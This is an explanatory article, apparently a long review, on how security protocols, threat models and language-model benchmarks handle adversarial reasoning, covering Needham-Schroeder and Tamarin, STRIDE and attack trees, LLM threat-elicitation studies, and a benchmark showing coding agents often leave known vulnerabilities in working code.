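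Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to his reply, which becomes $\{B, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. If Ivan forwards this, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's, and she stops. Lowe conjectured that the revised protocol was safe, except perhaps from attacks that depend on the encryption method. For example, the attack would work again if the encryption scheme let Ivan replace Bob's name inside the ciphertext. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner later proved the repaired protocol secure with actual cryptographic algorithms in place of the symbolic ones (*Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, 2008).

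### How Tamarin and ProVerif search

Lowe (1996), in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, showed that FDR, a program that compares a system's possible behaviour with a specification, could find the attack. FDR also found the repaired protocol secure for a small system, and Lowe then proved that this result extends to systems of any size. Two widely used provers, Tamarin and ProVerif, both work with the Dolev-Yao attacker and an unlimited number of sessions, according to Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026) in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, so they don't need this separate proof.

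A Tamarin user describes each step of the protocol as a rule that lists what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. The user then writes lemmas, the properties that should hold. For Needham-Schroeder, a simplified lemma is:

$$\forall A, B, n, i:\ \mathrm{Commit}(B, A, n)\,@\,i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j:\ \mathrm{Running}(A, B, n)\,@\,j$$

If Bob finishes a session with Alice at time $i$ using nonce $n$, then Alice took part in a session with Bob using the same nonce at some time $j$. A full lemma excludes cases where the attacker holds Alice's or Bob's secret key, since impersonation would then be trivial.

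Tamarin assumes that the security property fails and searches for a run of the protocol in which it does. Here the search would go roughly as follows. Bob has finished a session with Alice, although she never ran one with him, so somebody else sent him $\{N_B\}_{K_B}$. To build that message, the attacker must have known $N_B$. Bob had sent $N_B$ encrypted under Alice's key, so the attacker must have got it from a later message that Alice encrypted for a user whose secret key the attacker holds. If the remaining conditions are consistent, Tamarin has found an attack and can print it step by step. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, the property is proved. The search may also go on forever, because the number of sessions is unlimited.

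The branch that leads to Ivan exists only if the attacker can hold some participant's secret key. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *MASTA* that Tamarin has the Dolev-Yao attacker built in, but its users add further powers, such as the compromise of long-term keys, as rules. Without the key-compromise rule, every participant is honest, and the same search can end in a proof that the original, flawed protocol is secure.

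ProVerif translates a protocol into if-then statements, such as "if the attacker knows these messages, the attacker can obtain that one", and checks whether they lead to a violation. Tudorache and colleagues describe it as generally more automatic than Tamarin, with built-in support for properties based on indistinguishability. Tamarin is better at protocols that depend on stored, changing state. Only 26.9% of the 53 recent studies they reviewed used it.

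Both tools assume perfect cryptography and check a description of the protocol, not the program that runs it. Symbolic terms take no time to decrypt, so the tools can't distinguish a server that reveals its key through small differences in response time from one that doesn't. A programmer who forgets to compare the returned $N_A$ with the original also breaks the protocol without affecting the proof.

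### Stating the adversary and the property

Using a prover involves stating the adversary and the property, translating them into a formal language, and finding a proof or an attack. Experts have traditionally done the first two steps and have often had to help with the third.

Language models are good at spotting passages about security, but much worse at picking out the properties that a prover could check. *SecGoal* (Huang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested this on the documents of 15 widely used protocols, including TLS 1.3 and the 5G authentication protocol. Two doctoral researchers marked 391 statements of security goals, starting from candidates that a language model had proposed, and a professor checked the statements. They supported 131 formal properties and made up only 2.5% of the text on average.

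Given a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 found supporting statements for 97.6% of the properties, but only 23.9% of the statements it extracted were genuine goals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 98.4% and 21.3%. Most of the others described mechanisms, implementation constraints or explanations, so a person would have to discard about three in four statements. Fine-tuning a much smaller model, Gemma2-9B, raised its share of genuine goals from 24.0% to 66.6% on protocols outside its training data, and it still covered 97.6% of the properties.

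These figures measure models only against what the documents state, because Huang and colleagues deliberately used the specifications as their answer key. A model could therefore score perfectly and still miss an assumption that nobody had written down, like the one behind the Needham-Schroeder flaw. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier formal analysis of 5G authentication identified goals and assumptions that the official specification did not state.

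### Translating into a formal language

*CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest test of translation. Its 700 instances, 100 in each of seven formal languages, cover 677 cryptographic schemes. Some languages use symbolic attackers and others support computational proofs. Each instance includes a plain-language description of the roles, messages and security goals, so the models did not have to decide what to prove.

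For tasks in which a verifier runs the model's output, the score combines the share of files that the verifier can analyse, $a$, with the correctness of the results on those files, $Q$:

$$S = \frac{2aQ}{a + Q}$$

A model therefore scores poorly if few of its files can be analysed, even when those files are mostly correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote analysable files in 15% of the generation attempts, with a correctness of about 0.625, for a score of 24.2 out of 100. The interpretation score also depends on how closely the model's explanations match the reference ones.

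| Task | Files analysed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Score, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation: explain existing formal code | 78% | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Completion: fill in missing parts | 62% | 74.4 | 51.5 |
| Correction: repair faulty code | 67% | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| Generation: write code from a description | 15% | 24.2 | 9.5 |
| Transformation: convert between languages | 14% | 13.3 | 0.0 |

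Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score of the nine models, 48.7 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 35.0. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe what language models could do in late 2026, but some of the errors are still instructive. DeepSeek-R1 left out the receiving steps and the security claims when it converted an authentication protocol, which made an insecure scheme appear safe. Grok-3 wrote a rule that sent a secret key over the network, which made a sound protocol appear insecure. The models were also worse at repairing a missing adversary action than a syntax error, for which the verifier supplies an error message.

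In the generation task, adding three examples to the prompt raised the average share of analysable files from 6.6% to 24.9%. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, helped it complete partial files but barely improved generation. Li and colleagues mostly scored one verdict per scheme, safe or unsafe, so a model could reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When they scored each property separately in two of the languages, the completion and correction results fell by about 10% on average.

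MASTA, from November 2026, tests newer models and lets them use Tamarin while they work. It is a scaffold in which the language model Qwen 3.5-plus plays three roles. The Architect writes the protocol and adversary rules, and the Auditor writes the security lemmas. The Arbiter reads Tamarin's verdicts and sends faulty work back to whichever agent produced it. After each new protocol rule, Tamarin checks that an honest session can still take place. Without that check, a formal model in which the protocol never runs would satisfy every secrecy lemma.

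Xiao and colleagues wrote prose descriptions of 10 protocols and, with a language model's help, made 139 variants. The changes were harmless in 101 variants and introduced a security flaw in 38. They compared MASTA with three general coding agents, which checked and revised their own work. All four systems had the same instructions, access to Tamarin, and up to an hour per task.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | MASTA (Qwen 3.5-plus) | OpenCode (Qwen 3.5-plus) | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
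|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message flow matches the reference | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.724 | 0.615 |
| Lemmas match the reference | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.643 | 0.586 |
| Tamarin's verdicts match | 0.567 | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.534 |
| Harmless changes appear in the model | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| Planted flaws lead to a failed lemma | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.753 | 0.961 |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the flaw was already in the prose. The agents only had to describe the protocol faithfully, and Tamarin found the attack. A bad description can also make a lemma fail, which would count as a detection. This is a serious possibility because MASTA's verdicts scored only 0.567 against the reference, although that score also includes a penalty for unusually short proofs.

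MASTA beat OpenCode on every measure with the same language model, which is good evidence that the scaffold helped. Xiao and colleagues also ran MASTA without the Arbiter on five protocols, and three of the five measures fell to zero. They conclude that separate scheduling is essential, but OpenCode had no Arbiter either and scored far above zero. MASTA's scores may have fallen only because its other two agents were built to depend on the Arbiter.

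The language models may have been trained on some public Tamarin models of these protocols, which could have inflated their scores. The agents also received templates that fixed the form of each lemma and defined terms such as "honest" and "key reveal". None of the five measures evaluates the adversary rules separately. So the results show that current language models can turn prose into usable formal descriptions with a prover's feedback, but not how often they would include the dishonest participant on their own.

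### Finding the proof

A correct description doesn't guarantee that Tamarin will finish its search. According to Cosler and colleagues, earlier researchers spent 12 person-months analyzing the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 and six to seven analyzing SPDM, a protocol for authenticating devices. A significant part of that time went into finding rules of thumb to guide the search.

In May 2026 Cosler and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can replace some of this work. They trained a neural network, not a language model, from scratch on its own attempts at each protocol. At each point Tamarin lists the permitted proof steps, and the network estimates which are promising and how far away a proof is. A search program then explores several possibilities, while Tamarin carries out the steps and checks the finished proof. The network can learn from any branch it closes, even if the rest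 of the proof is unfinished.

On WPA2, the system proved 73 of 85 lemmas, compared with 43 for Tamarin's standard strategies and 75 with hand-written guidance. On 5G authentication, it proved all 13, compared with 9 and 12 respectively. It did worse on SPDM, proving 37 of 49 lemmas against 43, partly because expanding a single point in the search could take up to 90 minutes. It also struggled with lemmas that ask for an example of a successful run, which often lies deep in the search. Many of its proofs were much shorter. For one 5G handover protocol, the average length fell from about 9,532 steps to 17 on the lemmas that both methods solved. The hardest protocols took between 4.5 and 20 hours.

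A bad choice by the neural network wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because Tamarin checks every step. Human experts wrote all the protocol descriptions, adversary rules and lemmas, and the system could not detect mistakes in them.

### What "any input" covers in the 123-library project

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which a language model wrote the proofs itself. It covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes programs, meaning it runs them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they cover programming errors that a proof about a protocol would miss.

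OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes Anthropic's technique for formally verifying existing software with AI. Software converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proofs for the proof checker Rocq. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

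The guarantee has a precise scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives it as 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux system. For each test program $T$, the theorem has roughly this form:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ with } |x| < 64\text{ MB}: \quad T(x) \text{ exits normally}$$

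Exiting normally means that the program does not crash, make a memory-safety error or fail a built-in assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Within the modelled computer, this guarantee meets the worst-case standard with $\varepsilon = 0$ against an attacker who can only choose $x$.

The theorem doesn't cover a longer input, a library function that the test never calls, or hardware that behaves differently from the modelled processor. It also doesn't require the output to be correct or appropriate for the person who receives it. The shop's invoice function could satisfy the same kind of theorem for every possible invoice number, because it doesn't crash when it returns a neighbour's invoice.

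### How much adversarial reasoning a prover supplies

These projects divide the work in very different ways:

| Work | States the adversary and property | Translates them | Finds the proof or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Language model picks goals out of documents | Language model fills in structured properties, but writes no runnable code | Not part of the test |
| Li and colleagues | Benchmark supplies a description | Language model | Seven verification tools |
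| Xiao and colleagues | Language model, using fixed templates | Language model | Tamarin |
| Cosler and colleagues | Human experts | Human experts | Neural network chooses steps and Tamarin checks them |
| Anthropic | Existing fuzz tests | Conversion software | Claude writes the proof and Rocq checks it |

A language model may have less need to think like an attacker if a prover can search for attacks instead. Someone who writes down the Needham-Schroeder messages without imagining two overlapping sessions can still get Lowe's attack from a prover, provided the description allows for a dishonest user. Formalisation also helps with ordinary code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and received 16 sets of proposed code changes that fixed bugs.

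But the prover covers only the attacker powers included in the description and checks only the properties that someone wrote. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the formal-methods company Runtime Verification, argue that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now specifications, models and assumptions. So success with Tamarin, as with CryptanalysisBench, is mainly evidence that a language model can apply an adversary model that the tool and templates largely supply.

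Mistakes that give the attacker too much power are also easier to notice than mistakes that give it too little. If the description makes the attacker too powerful, Tamarin prints an attack, and a reader can follow the steps and see that one of them is unrealistic. If the description leaves out the dishonest participant, Tamarin may report a proof, with no step that points to the omission. The framework in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) addresses this by adding a human check before the prover runs. The language model first fills in a structured summary of the protocol, including the proof targets and the assumptions about who may be compromised. An interface then highlights the entries in which the model has least confidence. That could catch a doubtful assumption, but if the model confidently treats every participant as honest, the reviewer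 might get no warning.

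## Threat models in software engineering, and models that write them

For most software, engineers never write a security game or a formal description that a prover could check. They can still write a threat model that describes the software's assets, trust boundaries and likely attackers. They use ordinary prose, diagrams and lists, and often start at a whiteboard.

### Four questions and a diagram

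The consultant Adam Shostack developed a widely used method between 2006 and 2014. It consists of four questions, and Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording of each:

1. "What are we working on?" He avoids the word "building" because it invites a team to reopen finished parts of the system, which are expensive to change.
2. "What can go wrong?" People can answer this without first agreeing on what counts as a threat.
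3. "What are we going to do about it?" A team may remove a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or accept it.
4. "Did we do a good job?" This covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient.

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for people who draft web standards, adds a question about who may use the design or be affected by it.

Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the diagram's four basic elements: external entities (such as users), processes, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. Teams then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for blockchain developers, likewise tells teams to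 identify where one part of a system relies on another.

Suppose a small company lets customers upload files and share them by link. The external entities are the customer and the recipient, who may not have an account. The web application is one process, and another makes a preview image of each upload. One data store holds the files, and a second records their owners, links and viewers. The files are the obvious assets, but Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* also counts intangible ones such as customer trust and availability.

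Requests from the internet cross a trust boundary when they reach the web application. Uploaded files cross another when they reach the preview program. An engineer could easily overlook the second boundary because the file is already on the company's own server, even though a stranger may have chosen every byte of it.

### What STRIDE prompts, and what it leaves to the analyst

STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is an acronym for six categories of threat. An analyst goes through a diagram of the system and considers the relevant categories for each element.

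| Category | What the attacker does | Example in the file service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as someone else | Logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Replaces a file that the recipient may only read |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Deletes a shared file and denies it, when the service keeps no log |
| Information disclosure | Sees data without permission | Guesses a link and downloads the file |
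| Denial of service | Stops other people using the system | Uploads enormous images until previews stop working |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that the system never granted | Takes control of the preview program through a malicious upload |

STRIDE associates data stores with information disclosure, so an analyst who reaches the file store has to ask who could fetch a file without permission. If each link ends in the upload's number, a stranger can fetch files by counting upwards. The analyst can find this threat without knowing anything about the customers.

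Now suppose many customers are property developers. They put building plans in a shared folder and send the link to every construction firm bidding for the job. The service shows each visitor who else has opened the folder. Office teams like this feature, but here it lets bidders see which rivals are competing, contact them and fix prices. Nobody has bypassed a login, and every component works as designed.

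An analyst who notices this can classify it as information disclosure. But the diagram shows only that "recipients" view a list, not that they are competitors. W3C's question about the people affected might reveal this, if someone who knows the business is there to answer it.

### Attack trees

STRIDE starts from the parts of the system. An attack tree, which Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced for computer security, starts from the attacker's goal. The goal is the root, and the branches are ways to reach it. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while an AND node needs all of them. If the analyst estimates what each step costs, the costs pass up the tree:

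$$\mathrm{cost(OR)} = \min_i c_i, \qquad \mathrm{cost(AND)} = \sum_i c_i$$

For the file service, take the goal of reading a customer's private file. With invented prices, an attacker could guess a long random link (\$1 billion), bribe an employee (\$20,000), or take over the customer's account, which requires both the password (\$50) and a way past the second login step (\$2,000). The cheapest attack costs

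$$\min(1{,}000{,}000{,}000,\; 20{,}000,\; 50 + 2{,}000) = \$2{,}050$$

Longer links would not change this figure. A second login step that costs \$50,000 to defeat would raise it to \$20,000, because bribery would then be the cheapest route.

Schneier adds that the tree is useful only when combined with knowledge about the attackers. Bored graduate students, for example, will probably not resort to bribery. Each goal also needs its own tree. This one covers reading a private file, so it leaves out the bidders, who want to know who else has opened a file they are all allowed to read.

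### Coverage and exactness

Threat models cover much that cryptographic games leave out. Schneier's attack tree for the email encryption program PGP includes hidden cameras, keystroke recorders and malicious software on the recipient's computer. He concluded that the choice of algorithm and key length probably mattered least to PGP's overall security. An indistinguishability game covers only the branch for attacks on the encryption itself.

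A software threat model is less exact than the reduction for ElGamal. It lists only attacks that somebody thought of, while the reduction also covers methods that nobody has imagined, and no calculation can settle whether the team that wrote the threat model did a good job. To fill gaps, Schneier suggested passing the attack tree to another person and repeating this, possibly for months, but he conceded that people might still forget an attack.

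The choice of scope can also hide threats. Shostack advises each team to focus on the part it is working on, because a broader analysis yields a smaller share of findings that anyone can act on. This is sensible for a busy team, but separate teams could miss an attack that combines their components, much as Lowe's attack on Needham-Schroeder combined two sessions.

### What three methods missed at one company

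In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three published threat-modelling methods for AI systems to a small company's software, which used language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. The diagram of the software had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. For comparison, they used a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security organisation, though one of the ten did not apply.

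All three methods identified leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data and excessive resource use. Two also identified prompt injection, in which text in an email or attachment overrides the language model's instructions. The third missed it because it relied on STRIDE and older categories of attack on machine learning. None identified the other five applicable risks, including compromised suppliers, careless handling of model outputs, and giving a model too much freedom to act. One method devoted a main category to attacks on the company's own models, although the company used models from an outside provider.

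Seven members of the development team then read a report on the results. They gave all three methods their lowest marks for threats that arise from how people use the system. They also wanted templates and a connection to their issue tracker, so that the findings would become tasks. One said that the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. These opinions come from a single company and are based on the report, since the developers had not used the methods themselves.

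Adding categories is an obvious response. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) added a seventh category, for attacks specific to AI agents, and fine-tuned three diagram-reading models to apply all seven. The roughly 1,200 diagrams and their labels were synthetic, so success on them is weak evidence that a model can find threats in real systems. Adding a category also doesn't help with the bidders.

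### Sorting 5G threats into categories

Several studies test whether language models can assign STRIDE categories to threats that someone has already found. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, May 2026) tested eight small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on six threats to 5G mobile networks. Three of the models had extra training (domain adaptation) on telecommunications text, and one on cybersecurity text.

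In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a 5G security expert, listed the six categories, asked it to name every category that applied without explaining its answer, and then described the threat. The "few-shot" version also included four other threats with their correct labels. The researchers varied whether they used the model's chat template, the message format it had learned in training, and whether they took its single most probable answer or combined ten sampled ones. This made 52 configurations.

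Six threats and six categories give 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the answer to 14 of them was yes. The main score combines correct labels ($TP$), wrong labels ($FP$) and missed labels ($FN$), then applies a penalty for the share of unusable answers, $u$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}\,(1 - u)$$

These are the scores for the most probable answer, with a chat template where the model had one:

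| Model | Extra training | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 46.2% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Tele-it | Telecoms | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Cybersecurity | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Tele-it | Telecoms | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | None | 51.6% | 51.3% |
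| Llama-3.2-1B-Tele-it | Telecoms | 31.3% | 25.0% |

The best score in the study was 68.75%, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four examples and no chat template. It found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added seven wrong ones. Under the same conditions, the cybersecurity model scored 49.0%, although it had beaten Llama-3.1 when both used their templates. The larger models usually did better, but neither size nor domain adaptation gave reliable results.

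Even the better scores are less impressive than they look, because ticking every category for every threat would score 56%, and only eight of the 52 configurations beat that. The smallest general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, did almost exactly this when given no examples. It chose 29 of the 30 possible labels in its usable answers, which helps explain why it outscored two larger general-purpose models.

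Some answers were unusable because they were empty, contained only code, used categories outside STRIDE, or gave an explanation that contradicted the label. One answer called spoofing a denial-of-service threat, and another cited a technical standard that the researchers could not find. In the worst configuration, 70% of the sampled answers were unusable. No answer expressed uncertainty, but the models had been instructed to list only categories.

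Larger models had also struggled a year earlier. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Sonar the names of the same six threats. The models averaged 63% accuracy over the 36 decisions with no examples or internet access, and 71% with both. Selecting none of the threats would have scored 61%. All five models are old by late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

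### Whether a label shows reasoning about an attacker

In these tests a person has already found the attack, and the model only has to name its type. The 2026 descriptions often include the answer. The one for eavesdropping mentions information disclosure, spoofing and tampering, which are the three correct labels. One of the four examples closely resembles a test threat and has the same labels. In the 2025 study, every model labelled that threat perfectly when given the examples but no internet access. A model could do this by matching words, without considering what an attacker wants.

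A label marked wrong doesn't show that a model misunderstood the threat. In one threat, an attacker impersonates part of the network. All five models in the 2025 study called this spoofing, which is a reasonable reading of the category, but the answer key accepts only information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models labeled the threat from the network's perspective, while the key used the user's, and acknowledge that their labels may not be the only valid ones.

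The models' failures on second-order threats are more informative. Given only the name of the eavesdropping threat, the models in the 2025 study nearly always labeled it as information disclosure alone. The answer key also includes spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper can replay captured messages. A model must reason about the attacker's next step to produce those labels, unless it has memorized them from a published standard.

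### Threat models written from a design

Finding threats from a description of the system is harder. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists written by novices and experts, for two applications that use biometric login. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, particularly at finding the threats that experts had identified. The choice of prompt and the underlying model's reasoning ability affected the results about equally. Software matched the threats by similarity of wording, so it may have missed matches that people would have accepted.

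Threat lists written by experts are also imperfect answer keys, because experts overlook threats and disagree. In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), a language model extracted threats to a type of mobile network from research papers and found some that were missing from the researchers' own list. The model did not have to work out these threats from a design, though, because the papers described them.

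In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two practice applications with 70 known vulnerabilities between them instead of human lists. They gave architecture and data-flow diagrams to ThreMoLIA, a scaffold they had built around GPT-5, and to Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool. For each vulnerability, an expert then judged whether any listed threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

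ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered 39. One that only ThreMoLIA found was an insecure direct object reference, the same kind of fault as the one in the invoice function. Microsoft's tool also missed all ten vulnerabilities in a banking application's AI customer support.

Part of ThreMoLIA's lead came from combining the results of two prompts for the banking application. With only a diagram, it covered 46 of that application's 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. The score also does not penalize irrelevant threats, so a long list of vague warnings could score well. GPT-5 may have seen the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them.

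A team also has to decide which threats deserve its time. According to *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 lower on average than human experts did. The models may underestimate attackers, or the experts may be too cautious, and the ratings alone don't show which.

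Companies are adopting language models for threat modelling before better evidence is available. *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) links to an account of how the travel company TUI uses Amazon's language-model service to support threat modelling for more than 100 teams. *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* (Yun, 2026) reports that everyone on the training courses was at least a little confused about language models, including people who use them daily.

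### What a better test would need

A better test would give the model a design and some facts about the business, and leave it to find the attacks. Each answer would have to state who the attacker is, what they want, what access they start with and how they reach the goal. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that such answers be judged on whether they fit the particular system, explain why the threat matters, identify the design flaw and propose a remedy. An answer such as "An attacker may access sensitive data" would fail nearly all of these criteria.

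The answer key could start with known vulnerabilities, but it would also need threats like the one from the bidders, where no component is faulty. Scores should fall for irrelevant threats as well as missed ones. To test for real reasoning, an evaluator could present the file service twice, once with colleagues sharing a folder and once with rival firms, and see whether the model flags the viewer list as a threat only in the second case. The diagram would be identical, so a model that only matched categories to components would give the same answer both times.

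The test should also repeat each case in different words. The *Shostack + Friends Blog* warns that small changes in wording that mean nothing to a human reader can dramatically alter a language model's behaviour. A threat that disappears when the description is rephrased is a poor basis for a design decision, or for tools that search code using a written threat model.

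## What coding models do when security is not mentioned

Most people who ask a language model for code describe what the program should do without first drawing a diagram or listing attackers. They try it out, often without ever reading the code, a habit known as vibe coding. Any adversary model for the program then has to come from the language model.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents under these conditions in October. Its benchmark, LSCBench, uses 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 come from public records. Security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code.

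### How the benchmark keeps security out of the request

Each scenario starts from a working project that contains the vulnerability. Wu and colleagues made 450 tasks by removing the vulnerable code at the function, file or repository level. In one scenario, a web service runs a system command to mount a disk. The function task removes only the method that builds the command, the file task removes the whole source file, and the repository task removes the surrounding package. On average, the agents had to replace 155 lines in function tasks, 1,782 in file tasks and 4,120 in repository tasks.

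The specifications describe only what the code should do. A language model drafted them without seeing the repair. Five experts and a second agent, which used the same model but could see the repair, then rewrote any clause that revealed the repair or required the flaw, so that both the vulnerable and the repaired program fit the specification.

Two hidden sets of tests graded each result. The functional tests checked ordinary behaviour, and the security tests attacked the running program. As a control, Wu and colleagues pasted the lines of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which do not affect how the program runs. They rejected any security test that this version passed, because an agent could pass such a test by writing the right text without fixing the vulnerability.

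The agents worked without internet access and had one attempt per task. Five models ran in the Claude Code scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. All six used their highest reasoning setting.

### Working code that stays vulnerable

| Model | Passes functional tests | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code | Scenarios secured at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
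| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Even with the best models, about three quarters of the working code contained the vulnerability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint pass rate was low mostly because of code that didn't work. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score but the lowest joint pass rate.

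The last column comes closest to testing consistency. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 of the 150 scenarios at one or more of the three sizes, but only 18 at all three. The models also succeeded on different tasks. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were secured by at least one of the six models, but only 19 by all six.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks. The rate rose by smaller amounts for Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3 but fell for the other three models, most sharply for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that the rate holds steady or rises with task size for every model.

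These rates don't estimate how often everyday code is vulnerable, because every scenario is a place where somebody has already made a security mistake, and for the public cases the researchers favoured large projects and complicated fixes. Code that passes may also contain other flaws, since the tests only check whether it resists attacks on the known one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found few secure solutions on SusVibes, a benchmark of feature requests in real Python projects, where the average rate across 12 agent set-ups was below 10%.

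### Which weaknesses the agents avoided

Wu and colleagues sorted the flaws into eight families according to what the defence has to do. These are the results for all six models combined:

| Weakness family | What the defence involves | Scenarios | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Checking sizes, empty values and whether memory is still in use | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Keeping file access inside the permitted folder | 24 | 24.3% |
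| Injection | Keeping data separate from commands | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Not building arbitrary objects from a file | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | Checking who may do what | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Deciding which inputs to reject | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Deciding what the server may fetch for a user | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Deciding which data to withhold | 8 | 0.7% |

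The last two families are small, but the agents rarely produced secure code in either. They secured one of 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks. For server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something on the attacker's behalf, they secured three of 126.

The fault in the invoice function belongs to a weakness class called authorisation through a user-controlled key, which LSCBench covers with seven scenarios. In 126 attempts, the agents produced working code 124 times. They blocked the attack 25 times, or in about one attempt in five, by adding an ownership check that nobody had asked for.

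Wu and colleagues distinguish local checks from unstated policies. A programmer can tell from a loop that a list might be empty, but can't tell from the code which data a customer shouldn't see. They conclude that current agents secure code "as a side effect of writing it well" and don't anticipate how people will use and attack it once it is running.

Some results do not fit the division suggested by the two ends of the table. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's input as code, is in the middle-ranking injection family, yet the agents secured it in only 4.9% of attempts. They added missing authentication in 33.3% of attempts, even though who must log in is a matter of policy. The 33.3% figure comes from just two scenarios.

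### Thirty-three checks and no hostile file

In one of the Java scenarios, a service stores configuration settings. Users can export their settings as a compressed archive of text files and import the archive again later. The agent had to rebuild the source file that handles the export and import. According to the specification, each text file "is parsed as YAML into a mapping", meaning a list of names and values in a common format, and the agent could choose the parser settings.

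Kimi-K3 read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines and compiled the project. It then wrote a test program with 27 checks. While running them, it found that the code reported success with zero settings imported when given a corrupt archive, although the specification required an error. It fixed this, extended the tests to 33 checks, and submitted the work after all of them passed. The code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests.

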